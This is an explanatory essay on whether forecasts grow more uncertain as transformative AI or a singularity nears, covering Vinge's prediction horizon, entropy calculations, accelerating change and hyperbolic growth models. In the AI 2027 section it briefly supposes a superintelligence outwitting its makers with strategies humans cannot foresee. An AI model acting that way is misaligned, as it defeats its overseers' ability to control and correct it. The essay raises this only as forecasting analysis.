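# Does uncertainty about the future grow as transformative AI or a technological singularity approaches?

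## What it would mean for uncertainty to grow

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which machine intelligence makes change so fast or so strange that we can no longer rely on past trends as a guide. Some writers think the future becomes harder to predict as we approach that point, and impossible to predict when we reach it. Others think this is wrong, true only of certain questions, or too vague to be true or false.

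People already make plans based on forecasts about AI decades ahead, so it matters whether uncertainty is growing or shrinking. Yet two people with exactly the same beliefs about what is coming and when can give opposite answers. A few definitions and some arithmetic show how.

### The vocabulary

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It doesn't have to beat people at everything. AI that could do the work of human researchers might be enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that such AI would probably drive very rapid technological development.

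In *FAQ*, a mailing-list post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence by its ability, as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He left open whether such an intellect would be conscious, and whether it would run on a computer or on a human brain with extra circuitry. A superintelligence that its owners kept in a sealed room might transform nothing, so an AI could be superintelligent without being transformative.

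The word "singularity" is troublesome because it has several meanings. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who did most to popularise it, chose it by analogy with mathematics and physics. Vinge (2005) explained in a talk that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity breaks down, though nothing need become infinite there. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is intrinsically less knowable. Other writers have since used the word differently. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg, lists nine meanings. One is the moment when a growth curve stops accelerating and starts to level off, which is close to the opposite of what most people have in mind. Another is progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible.

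He also notes that the meanings fall into three main groups, and he credits Bostrom with seeing this first. Bostrom drew the distinctions in 1998, in a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised. As Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, recounts, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, thirteen did so, and Vinge answered them. Bostrom's complaint was that "the singularity" ran together ideas that could be true or false separately:

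- Verticality: technological change becomes extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: minds much more capable than ours come into existence.
- Unpredictability: there is a point beyond which we can foresee next to nothing.

Only Unpredictability bears directly on whether uncertainty grows. Verticality doesn't imply growing uncertainty. An economy that doubled every month by making more of the same goods would be changing extremely fast but would be easy to forecast. Superintelligence doesn't obviously imply growing uncertainty either, though many people have argued that it does. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, has a short entry that treats this idea as a separate thesis. Its *Event Horizon Thesis* is that superintelligence would bring results that are alien and unpredictable in a way that no earlier technology's were.

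In his reply to the commentators, Vinge accepted part of this. He called Verticality a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, and he kept the "prediction horizon" as part of what he had meant by "singularity". But the version he defended most firmly was milder, that progress in a world with superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Such progress would be far from unknowable, so we could still make plenty of useful forecasts, though worse ones than we are used to.

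The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) went further than Bostrom and pointed out that the bolder forms of these ideas contradict one another. For example, someone might forecast the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person expects fast change but denies that such AI makes prediction impossible. So evidence of rapid progress is not necessarily evidence for Unpredictability, and it may even count slightly against it if the progress follows a steady curve.

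Another reason to keep Unpredictability out of the definition of a singularity is that it would make the singularity relative to the observer and the moment. Bostrom (1997) raised this objection in *Re: Black Goo*, after a mailing-list correspondent defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. If Bostrom found a way to make one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, then for him no singularity would occur, even if growth and computing power were exploding around him. He suggested "the horizon" as a better name for what the correspondent was describing. The objection is about words, but it also shows that unpredictability is a relation between a forecaster and a question, so anyone asking whether it is growing has to specify whose forecasts and which question they mean.

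### How to measure it

A forecast distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to the possible answers to a question. For the question "In which year will the transition come?", where the transition means the arrival of transformative AI or of a singularity, it is a list of years with a probability for each, and perhaps one for "never". Dispersion is how widely the distribution is spread, and there are several ways to measure it.

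Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in ordinary units such as years. A percentile range gives two points with a stated share of the probability between them. For example, a forecaster might put a 10% chance on the transition coming by 2032 and a 90% chance on its coming by 2048. Both measures require answers that lie along a scale, so neither works for a question like "Which country will get there first?" Variance also can't be calculated if "never" has a positive probability, because "never" has no distance from the mean.

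Entropy gets round this by ignoring distances. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for a fair coin, and log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, for a question with twenty equally likely answers. A yes-or-no question with a 25% chance of yes has an entropy of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or 0.81 bits. The entropy of a yes-or-no question can never exceed 1 bit, however little anyone knows about it.

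Entropy ignores the distances between answers. A forecaster who thinks 2031 and 2032 equally likely has 1 bit of entropy, and so does one who thinks 2031 and 2131 equally likely, although the standard deviation is half a year for the first and fifty years for the second. Entropy also depends on how finely the answers are divided. Splitting twenty equally likely years into 240 equally likely months raises it from 4.32 bits to 7.91 without any change in what the forecaster believes about the world. Comparisons over time are therefore reliable only when the list of answers stays the same.

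The uncertainty discussed so far is the dispersion within one person's forecast. Disagreement is the spread between different forecasters' central estimates, and the two can change independently. If one expert is sure that the transition will come in 2035 and another is sure that it will come in 2065, neither forecast has any dispersion, but they are thirty years apart. If both experts instead give every year from 2031 to 2050 the same probability, their disagreement is zero, but each forecast has a standard deviation of nearly six years. A survey that publishes only each respondent's best guess measures disagreement but not dispersion. Averaging everyone's probability distributions mixes the two. For the experts who are sure of 2035 and 2065, the averaged distribution has a standard deviation of fifteen years, although each expert's own standard deviation is zero.

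### Which question?

Even with one forecaster and one measure, "Is the future getting harder to predict?" has more than one reading. It can refer to a fixed date or to a fixed distance ahead, and the answers can differ. For example, the weather forecast for Saturday normally gets better from Monday to Friday. Over the same week, the forecast for five days ahead may get worse, because a stormy season is setting in and each new five-day window holds more unsettled weather than the last.

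A fixed-date question is about one calendar date and is asked again as that date approaches. "What will the weather be on Saturday?" and "What will the world be like in 2040?" are examples. A fixed-distance question, such as "What will the weather be in five days?", is about the world a set time ahead, so its target date moves each time someone asks it. With AI there is also the timing question, which is when the transition will happen. People arguing about the singularity switch between these three questions without much warning, although uncertainty changes quite differently in each.

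A hypothetical forecaster is certain that the transition will come between 2031 and 2050 and thinks each of those twenty years equally likely. She changes her forecast only by ruling out years that pass without a transition. The table gives the entropy of her forecast, in bits, on a question of each kind. The last two columns apply if the transition has still not come.

| Question | End of 2020 | End of 2025 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 | End of 2040 |
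|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Within the next ten years?" (fixed-distance) | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| "By the end of 2040?" (fixed-date) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| "Which year?" (timing) | 4.32 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 3.91 | 3.32 |

The fixed-distance row shows her answer for the next ten years. At the end of 2020, that window runs to 2030, before any of her possible years, so she is certain the answer is no. At the end of 2025, it runs to 2035 and includes five of her twenty possible years, so the chance of a yes is 25%. At the end of 2030, it includes ten of the twenty, so the chance is 50%. At the end of 2035, fifteen possible years remain and ten of them fall inside the window, so a yes is twice as likely as a no. At the end of 2040, all the remaining years fall inside it, so she is certain the answer is yes.

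Between 2020 and 2030 she learns nothing, yet her uncertainty about the next ten years rises from zero to the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Her uncertainty about 2040 and about the year doesn't change. After 2030, the values in every row fall. So the same belief gives uncertainty that rises, stays level or falls, depending on which question we ask and when.

Uncertainty can grow even when the question has a fixed date. Suppose the same forecaster is asked whether the transition will come by the end of 2045. Until 2030 she gives it a 75% chance, which corresponds to 0.81 bits of entropy. If 2035 passes without a transition, she lowers the chance to two in three, or 0.92 bits, and if 2040 also passes without one, she lowers it to one in two, or 1 bit. On average, though, she should expect her uncertainty to fall. In 2030 she sees a one-in-four chance that the transition will arrive by the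 end of 2035 and settle the question, so her expected entropy at that date is three quarters of 0.92, or 0.69 bits, which is less than the 0.81 she started with. By a general theorem, new evidence never increases entropy on average, though it can in individual cases.

The evidence also might not come early. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* cites the physicist James Clerk Maxwell on "singular points", such as the top of a watershed, where an imperceptible nudge decides which of two valleys we go down into. Someone balanced there with no idea which way the nudge will come has 1 bit of uncertainty about the valley, which may last until the final moment and then drop to zero. If the transition is like that, a forecast for a fixed date could go for decades without improving and then improve all at once.

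### When, and what then

So far the forecaster has only said when the transition will come. Unpredictability is mostly a claim about what the world will be like afterwards, and the example stretches to cover that at the cost of one more assumption. Say that without a transition there are four equally likely ways for the world to look ten years on, which is 2 bits, and that with one there are 1,024, which is 10 bits. The numbers are arbitrary. If p is the chance of a transition within the ten years, and no outcome is on both lists, her total uncertainty about the world ten years ahead is

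H(p) + (1 − p) × 2 + p × 10

where H(p) is the entropy of the yes-or-no question from the first row of the table. At the dates in the table, with the transition still to come in the last two, this gives 2 bits, then 4.8, 7, 8.3 and finally 10. On this question her uncertainty climbs the whole way and never comes back down before the transition. This is probably the most natural way to make precise what people mean when they say that the future is getting foggier.

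Her uncertainty about a fixed date changes less simply. Her uncertainty about the world at the end of 2040 is 7 bits until 2030. If the transition hasn't come by the end of 2035, her uncertainty falls to 5.6 bits, even if nothing else about 2040 has become clearer. If the transition has come by then, and living through it has taught her nothing about where it leads, her uncertainty rises to 10 bits.

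The result depends on those 10 bits, which were an assumption. Suppose the world after the transition also had only four equally likely forms, all different from the four on the other list. The same formula for the world ten years ahead then gives 2, 2.8, 3, 2.9 and 2 bits. The small, temporary rise comes entirely from not knowing whether the transition will happen within those ten years, and afterwards the future is as predictable as it was when she started.

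## The case that the future becomes unpredictable

Vernor Vinge met this problem as a science fiction writer. When he tried to publish a story about a human with superhuman intelligence, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it and told him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist can write about a character who is richer or stronger than himself, but he can't think of the plans that a much cleverer character would make.

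Vinge came to think that the same difficulty affected any realistic story set far enough ahead. In a 1983 magazine piece quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He thought a writer setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war along the way, to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible. In his own space novels, he instead divided the galaxy into Zones, which he described to the science-fiction magazine Strange Horizons as a "very tunable restriction on progress".

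### The opaque wall

Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that such writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought we would have to discard our models of the world when it arrived.

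Vinge didn't expect the future beyond the singularity to become easier to predict as we got closer. He thought the idea of a singularity would become commonplace, yet its arrival might still be "a great surprise and a greater unknown". He expected machines to take over higher and higher-level jobs, and radical ideas that had once taken decades to catch on to do so in about eighteen months. People could use these signs to tell that the transition was coming, but not to predict what would follow. The event that set it off might surprise even the researchers involved, and for the month or two afterwards Vinge had "only analogies" to offer, such as the rise of humankind.

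If a wall of this kind stands at a fixed date, it becomes harder over time to predict the world a set number of years ahead, but no harder to predict a particular year. Suppose the wall is at 2030. A writer in 1983 can see 47 years ahead, while a writer in 2020 can see only ten. From 2010 onwards, nobody can say what the world will be like twenty years later. But 2025 was always before the wall and 2035 was always beyond it, so neither year has become harder to foresee.

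Anders Sandberg distinguished this meaning of "singularity" from the others and called it a "prediction horizon", a point in time beyond which events are too weird for us to foresee or make much sense of. It is a limit on what we can know beforehand, though it is easily confused with the idea that people will turn into something more than human. If people merged with machines step by step, on a schedule everyone had foreseen, they would be transformed without any prediction horizon. A horizon also doesn't imply that anything miraculous lies beyond it, since the weirdness may come only from our ignorance.

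### The milder version

"Opaque" and "unknowable" are absolute words, and they drew most of the criticism in the debate that Robin Hanson organised in 1998. The commentators mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. This surprised Vinge a little, because the people he had talked to earlier had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's.

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that the gap between goldfish and people is special because people can think abstractly and goldfish can't. He argued that any creature capable of abstract thought can understand higher levels of thought at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version of his claim, but over the previous five or ten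 years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, but would draw on extraordinarily good intuitions from the rest of the system. Such a creature would be fairly easy to imagine, because most of what happens in our own minds is also hidden from the self-aware part.

Hal Finney, another participant, questioned the comparison in a post collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He pointed out that even insects predict a little of what humans do. A butterfly's instincts amount to a crude model of the world in which large animals are dangerous, and that model is right about a person with a net. Even if we are to posthumans as ants are to us, we might still get some simple things right about them.

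By mid-September 1998, Vinge was basing his argument on the milder claim from his replies, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". In *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list where the debate continued, Vinge (1998) added that this left the form of the post-human world very uncertain. He liked to speculate about that world, usually after admitting that he had no justification for doing so, and his speculations often contradicted one another.

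In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) had already accepted the weaker wording with little objection, writing that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that "unknowable" wasn't literal. They still disagreed about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that we can hardly picture what our descendants will become if they keep improving their technology for a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that changes of that size would probably happen within a few years, starting within a few decades. Hanson thought Vinge had no good argument for this. If faster thinking drives progress, it is odd that progress sped up so much over a hundred thousand years in which human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers became enormously faster in the twentieth century without speeding up economic growth much. Finney answered that there might be a threshold, and that computers in 1998 still did too little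 of the world's thinking to make a difference.

The weaker claim, that progress will become qualitatively less understandable, is much easier to believe than the opaque wall, but it doesn't specify how much less we will understand or how soon. It would hold if a forecaster's error on some question rose from 10% to 12%, and also if the forecaster could no longer say anything about the question. The stronger claim, that foresight fails, requires an explanation of what would make it fail. Vinge's writings contain two, one based on how clever the new minds are and the other on how fast they work.

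### Predicting a smarter mind

Someone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program by making those moves herself. So if the program always beats her, she can't predict all its moves. This generalizes to Vinge's Principle, that a less intelligent agent can't accurately predict every decision of a more intelligent one.

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof of the principle for superintelligence. What he sets out to prove is that we can't "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions that such a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know what it ultimately wants. The proof is by contradiction and goes as follows:

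1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition was false.

The proof rules out only a perfect record of prediction. A person who correctly predicts 999 of a machine's decisions but fails to predict a single brilliant one is still not as smart as the machine, so her success doesn't contradict the proof. The proof also doesn't show how many decisions we will fail to predict or how much they will matter. Yampolskiy acknowledges much of this. He writes that statistical predictions can still be better than chance, and that we can often foresee an overall result without knowing the steps. He accordingly concludes that we can make AI safer but never completely safe.

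The proof also holds only if the person works unaided. Engineers who run a copy of a system in advance, with exactly the same inputs, may be able to see what the original will do without being as smart as the system. Step 3 therefore doesn't follow for people with good enough tools, although this exception is narrower than it looks, because in practice engineers can't copy all the inputs a system would receive from the world.

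Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. With enough time, we might be able to predict the decisions of a weakly superhuman machine. If we knew today what question it would face next year, we could spend the year working on it and perhaps arrive at the same answer that the machine will reach in a second. This probably wouldn't work for strong superhumanity. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight.

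Yampolskiy supports his conclusion with results from theoretical computer science. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding, for every program, whether it will show a given kind of non-trivial behaviour. The results of some computations can also be learned only by running them. But these limits don't depend on how intelligent a program is. They applied equally to the computers of the 1950s, so they can't explain why the future should be getting harder to predict now. They also don't rule out predictions about particular programs or about large-scale behaviour. Yampolskiy himself cites Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that the coarse features of some processes can be predicted even when there is no shortcut for predicting their details.

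His practical examples are more relevant. The developers of Deep Blue (IBM's chess computer), Watson (a quiz-playing system) and AlphaZero (a board-game program) couldn't predict each system's next move or answer, only that it would try to win.

These systems played by fixed rules, which limit how uncertain anyone can be about their moves. In a chess position with thirty legal moves, a forecaster's uncertainty about the next move can't exceed log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, however capable the machine is. Outside games, nobody has a list of the legal moves. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, use the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for when an agent knows facts that we don't and can use them in strategies that we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. Yampolskiy quotes their main historical argument for taking this seriously, which is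 that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, although the two groups were biologically the same. A commander in the year 950 who tried to list every way a twentieth-century army could defeat him would have left out radar, antibiotics and the atomic bomb.

The case from minds is strongest where the true answer may be one that a forecaster hasn't thought of. Entropy, like every other measure of dispersion, is calculated over a list of possible answers. If the true answer isn't on the list, a forecaster can be very uncertain by every measure and still not uncertain enough. She can set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but she has little basis for deciding how much, and she can't use that entry to work out what to prepare for.

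None of this yet shows that uncertainty grows as the transition approaches. Vinge's Principle applies as soon as one agent is smarter than another, so on its own it doesn't imply that unpredictability keeps growing as the gap widens. Yampolskiy suggests a rule of thumb that would imply this: our surprise at what an agent does is proportional to the gap between its intelligence and ours. He doesn't derive the rule, and the chess example shows that it can't hold without limit when the options are fixed. I think most defenders of the view would accept that a better argument relies on the share of important decisions that machines make.

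Suppose that twenty independent decisions will shape the coming decade, and that a forecaster has half a bit of uncertainty about each decision a human makes and two bits about each one a superhuman machine makes. If humans make all twenty, her total uncertainty is 10 bits. If machines make ten, it is 25 bits, and if machines make all of them, it is 40. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how uncertainty could grow steadily rather than suddenly as people hand over control. The calculation assumes that different choices lead to different worlds. If the machines' choices all serve a goal that we know, we might be unsure of every step but fairly sure of the result. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty.

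### When more change fits into a year

Vinge argues that faster simulation would speed up change. Natural selection tests a design by building the animal and waiting to see whether it survives. Humans can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would bring another jump of the same kind. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen within a century.

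Change doesn't have to become any stranger for this to defeat a forecaster. Imagine someone who can foresee a fixed amount of change, say twenty units, where one unit is the amount that happens in a year at today's pace. If the pace stays the same, she can see twenty years ahead. If it jumps to twice the present level and stays there, she can see ten. If it keeps accelerating, she sees less still, because the later years in her window hold more change than the earlier ones. When the current pace is r units a year and doubles every d years, and she can foresee C units, the number of years she can see ahead is

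h = (d ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + C × ln 2 ÷ (r × d))

The table shows what happens if C is 20 and the pace doubles every five years.

| Years from now | Pace (today = 1) | How far ahead she can see | Furthest point in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.6 years | Year 9.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 3.8 years | Year 13.8 |
| 20 | 16 | 1.2 years | Year 21.2 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.3 years | Year 30.3 |

Her foresight shrinks from nearly ten years to less than four months, although she is as good at forecasting as ever. This is the clearest sense in which the future could become harder to predict as the transition approaches. But the date in the last column never gets earlier. Once she can foresee events up to a given date, she doesn't lose that ability, because the amount of change between now and that date can only fall as time passes. So acceleration that she knows about makes it harder to answer questions about a fixed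 number of years ahead, but easier to answer questions about a fixed date.

A forecaster who doesn't know that change is accelerating will overestimate how far ahead she can see. If she expects the pace to stay the same, she will think she can see twenty years ahead. When she learns that it doubles every five years, that range shrinks by more than half, and she can no longer predict what will happen by dates that had seemed clear. People who live through an unexpected acceleration might reasonably report that even fixed dates have become harder to predict.

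The argument also has a physical version. A rock is easier to predict than a block of computer chips. An enormous amount happens inside both at the smallest scale, but in the rock it averages out, so "the rock will not move" is a safe forecast. Engineers build chips so that the small events don't average out. Each one affects the next, and the final state depends on the whole calculation. To predict that state, you have to do much of the calculation yourself or find a way to approximate it.

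We can define the singularity as the moment when computation per gram of matter on Earth passes some threshold. As we approach it, more of the planet behaves like computer chips, which are harder to predict than rock. Before the threshold, someone might be able to predict the broad state of the world two months ahead, but afterwards the same person might manage barely a minute. This argument assumes that the results of the computation affect things we care about, since a data centre could run for a year and produce a single number that nobody uses. But it's easy to connect computers to things that matter, and people have strong reasons to do so.

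The natural reply is that clock time is the wrong measure, because it makes little difference in itself whether a given stretch of history takes a year or a minute. Someone who wants to steer events needs to see far enough ahead to cover a certain number of changes, or a certain amount of the world's total thinking, and she may be able to see just as much of that after the threshold as before it. In the table, the 0.3 years she can see ahead in year 30 contain the same twenty units of change as the twenty years she would see at today's pace. If her own thinking has sped up along with everything else, those few months will feel like twenty years, and she'll have just as long to think about what is coming.

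This reply fails for anyone who doesn't speed up. A person with an ordinary brain gets less than four months of thought to deal with twenty years' worth of change. Even someone who runs as a fast computer emulation of a human brain could fall behind. If others are building huge numbers of new thinking machines, her share of the world's thinking will shrink, and she will have more and more activity to keep track of for each thought she has.

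Keeping up might not be enough, either. Suppose she and the world both do ten times as much thinking. She could divide the world into ten parts and give each the effort she used to give the whole. But this works only if the parts don't affect one another much, and in a more tightly connected world they probably would. On the other hand, the connections between her own extra thoughts should help her too. Her rules of thumb, learned in the slower world, might also no longer work, and she would need time to learn new ones.

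Michael Lorrey had made a more optimistic argument in the 1998 discussion. He wrote that approaching the singularity would amplify our intelligence, so our ability to imagine what comes next should grow with it. The singularity would then be a horizon that recedes as we approach, and nobody would ever reach it. He thought the internet users of 1998 were already past the horizon from the perspective of some people on Earth.

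In the selection by Finney and colleagues, Vinge replied that a person who became greater than human might well see the horizon of prediction as having moved, but he doubted that "we" would be the right word for such a person. We could describe a child as an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that it seems strange to say the embryo's horizon has moved. If the change is that large, a future mind's ability to see further doesn't help the people who have to make plans now. Those people, like the voters and officials they need to persuade, have ordinary brains and normally won't speed up.

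### Writing past the wall

People who write detailed forecasts of AI have run into something like Vinge's difficulty. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He had intended to continue year by year to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) and beyond, but says he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

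In April 2025 he and his colleagues tried again and kept going. They described themselves as "highly uncertain" and hoped only that their story would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. In a co-author's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. The story changes in 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research itself. This takes them past the human level around the middle of the year and to superintelligence by early 2028.

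Both reasons for expecting foresight to fail take effect at that point. Until 2027 in the story, human researchers build the machines at a human pace, and a forecaster can extend existing trends. Afterwards, AI does more and more of the research, so the pace depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Small differences in that speedup compound, so two forecasters who disagree modestly about a single round of improvement would predict very different worlds after ten. If each round makes research 20% faster, ten rounds make it about six times as fast; at 40%, they make it about 29 times as fast.

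Campbell's objection also applies to the later part of the story. The authors can write that a superintelligence outwits its makers, but they can give it only strategies that humans can think of. If Vinge's Principle is right, a real superintelligence would probably use some strategies that aren't in any scenario. A detailed account of 2028 is therefore weak evidence that anyone can foresee 2028.

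Such scenarios can still be useful, and Vinge and the later forecasters agree on this. Vinge thought that if the transition was gradual, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death". Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a plainer reason in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He and his colleagues didn't think any good scenarios tried to follow events all the way through.

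## What growth models that reach infinity say about uncertainty

The argument from speed also has a mathematical version. Some formulas for the growth of population or output fit centuries of history quite well, but when we extend them, they reach infinity on a particular date and give no usable answer after it. If the world really followed such a formula, there would be a specific date beyond which we couldn't predict, and we could work out how uncertainty changes as that date approaches.

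### How growth can reach infinity on a date

An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. This is exponential growth, and it never reaches infinity, however long it lasts. Hyperbolic growth is growth whose rate rises with size, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest equation for it is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is output, t is time in years, and s and B are positive constants. Dividing both sides by y shows that the growth rate is s·y^B, so B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to output. If B is 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68% as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 68, the one after that takes 47, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 315 years.

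The solution of the equation is

y = (sB(t_c − t))^(−1/B)

where t_c is the explosion date, at which the formula reaches infinity. If output is y₀ at time zero, the explosion comes y₀^(−B) ÷ (sB) years later.

Output depends on the time left before the explosion, so a mistake about the explosion date, t_c, matters more when little time is left. Suppose a forecaster gets t_c wrong by one year and everything else right. The table shows the resulting error in her output forecasts for dates at various distances from the explosion she expects, with B at 0.55.

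| Years before the expected explosion | Forecast too high by a factor of (explosion is a year later) | Forecast too low by a factor of (explosion is a year earlier) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | infinite |

Uncertainty grows in this example because her error in the date stays at one year as the explosion approaches. She might instead get better at predicting the date as it gets closer. If her error were always a tenth of the time left, which is two years when the explosion is twenty years away and five weeks when it is one year away, her estimate of output would always be off by the same factor of 1.19. Whether uncertainty grows therefore depends on how quickly the error in the date shrinks.

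### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind is of human population. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that because people communicate and form coalitions, a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive, and may therefore grow faster. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so crowding slows their growth.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reaches infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. It puts the population very close to 179 billion divided by the number of years left until that date, so the population doubles each time half the remaining time passes.

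They also claimed that people could have made this forecast much earlier. Using the population figures of his own day, Charlemagne could have dated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the margin was about ten years. The margins for Charlemagne and Elizabeth are about a quarter of the time they had left, and those for Napoleon and 1960 are about a seventh. If these figures were right, the margin of error shrank at least in proportion to the time left, and forecasters had no reason to find the future harder to predict as doomsday approached.

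The next table compares the formula with actual population figures. Those up to 2019 come from the series in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, and the 2023 figure comes from Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
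| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 24.8 | 7.6 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

Von Foerster's formula predicted world population well for thirty years. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who thinks the formula beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. But population growth had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and from about 1993 the population fell below the formula's predictions. On the predicted date, a little over eight billion people were alive.

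Von Foerster and his co-authors had proposed avoiding this outcome by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then. It fell without the "peoplo-stat", the control mechanism they had envisaged. Some 2026 coverage misdescribed the mathematics. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), for example, attributed to von Foerster a population growing exponentially to infinity, but exponential growth can't reach infinity in a finite time.

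The formula did worse as the date approached, which is what the first table would lead us to expect. But the world's population didn't become harder to predict. Anyone who extended the recent trend in 2010 would have come close to the right figure for 2023. The wild numbers came from the formula, and they are evidence about the future only if the formula is right.

The margin of 5.5 years did not account for this, because it measured only how well the data fixed the date when the curve would reach infinity, given the shape the authors had assumed. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, sees the mistake as treating temporary demographic changes as timeless laws.

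Could anyone have seen the change coming from the population figures alone? Probably not until late. Yakovenko plots one divided by the population, which falls in a straight line when growth is hyperbolic and reaches zero at the explosion date. From about 1800 to 2000 the line is nearly straight and points to 2030. After 2000 the data bend away from it. He therefore replaces the time left, t_c − t, with

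√((t_c − t)² + 32²)

This never reaches zero, so the population peaks in 2030, at about 8.2 billion, and then declines. This formula and the explosive one differ by only 5% for 1930, a century earlier, but for 2010 the explosive one gives nearly twice as many people. Most of the data that fit the explosive formula would have fitted this one just as well.

The peak is also uncertain. Origo reports a United Nations projection of 10.3 billion people in 2084, two billion more than Yakovenko's peak and 54 years later. This is an ordinary disagreement, though, because both projections are finite.

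### Roodman's model of world output

Growth in economic output has slowed less than population growth. Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked what the history of output implies if we take the possibility of explosive growth seriously and account properly for chance.

His data are estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, they start at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and end at $73.6 trillion in 2019. The first figure is four million people multiplied by $400 each, a rough value for subsistence. His preferred series has only 35 observations, and he gives the early ones less weight because they are very uncertain.

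A plain hyperbolic curve has no room for luck. Roodman wanted a model in which a plague could set the world back by centuries, or someone could invent the wheel a thousand years early. His equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first term is the hyperbolic growth from before. The second is a steady gain or loss, which works as depreciation here because his estimate of δ is negative. In the last term, dW is a random shock in each instant that pushes output up or down, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Because later growth depends on output, one shock can change the timing of everything that follows. Roodman's less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), shows twenty simulated histories that all start from the same point in 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and some haven't exploded by 5000 CE.

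He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. However, in the fitted model, starting from output in 2019, the chance that output never explodes is only about 1 in 10^69.

The median explosion year, by which half the possible histories have exploded, is 1527 for a forecast starting in 10,000 BCE and 2047 for one starting in 2019. The second date is about five centuries later because that forecast is based on what happened up to 2019, including the fact that no explosion came in 1527.

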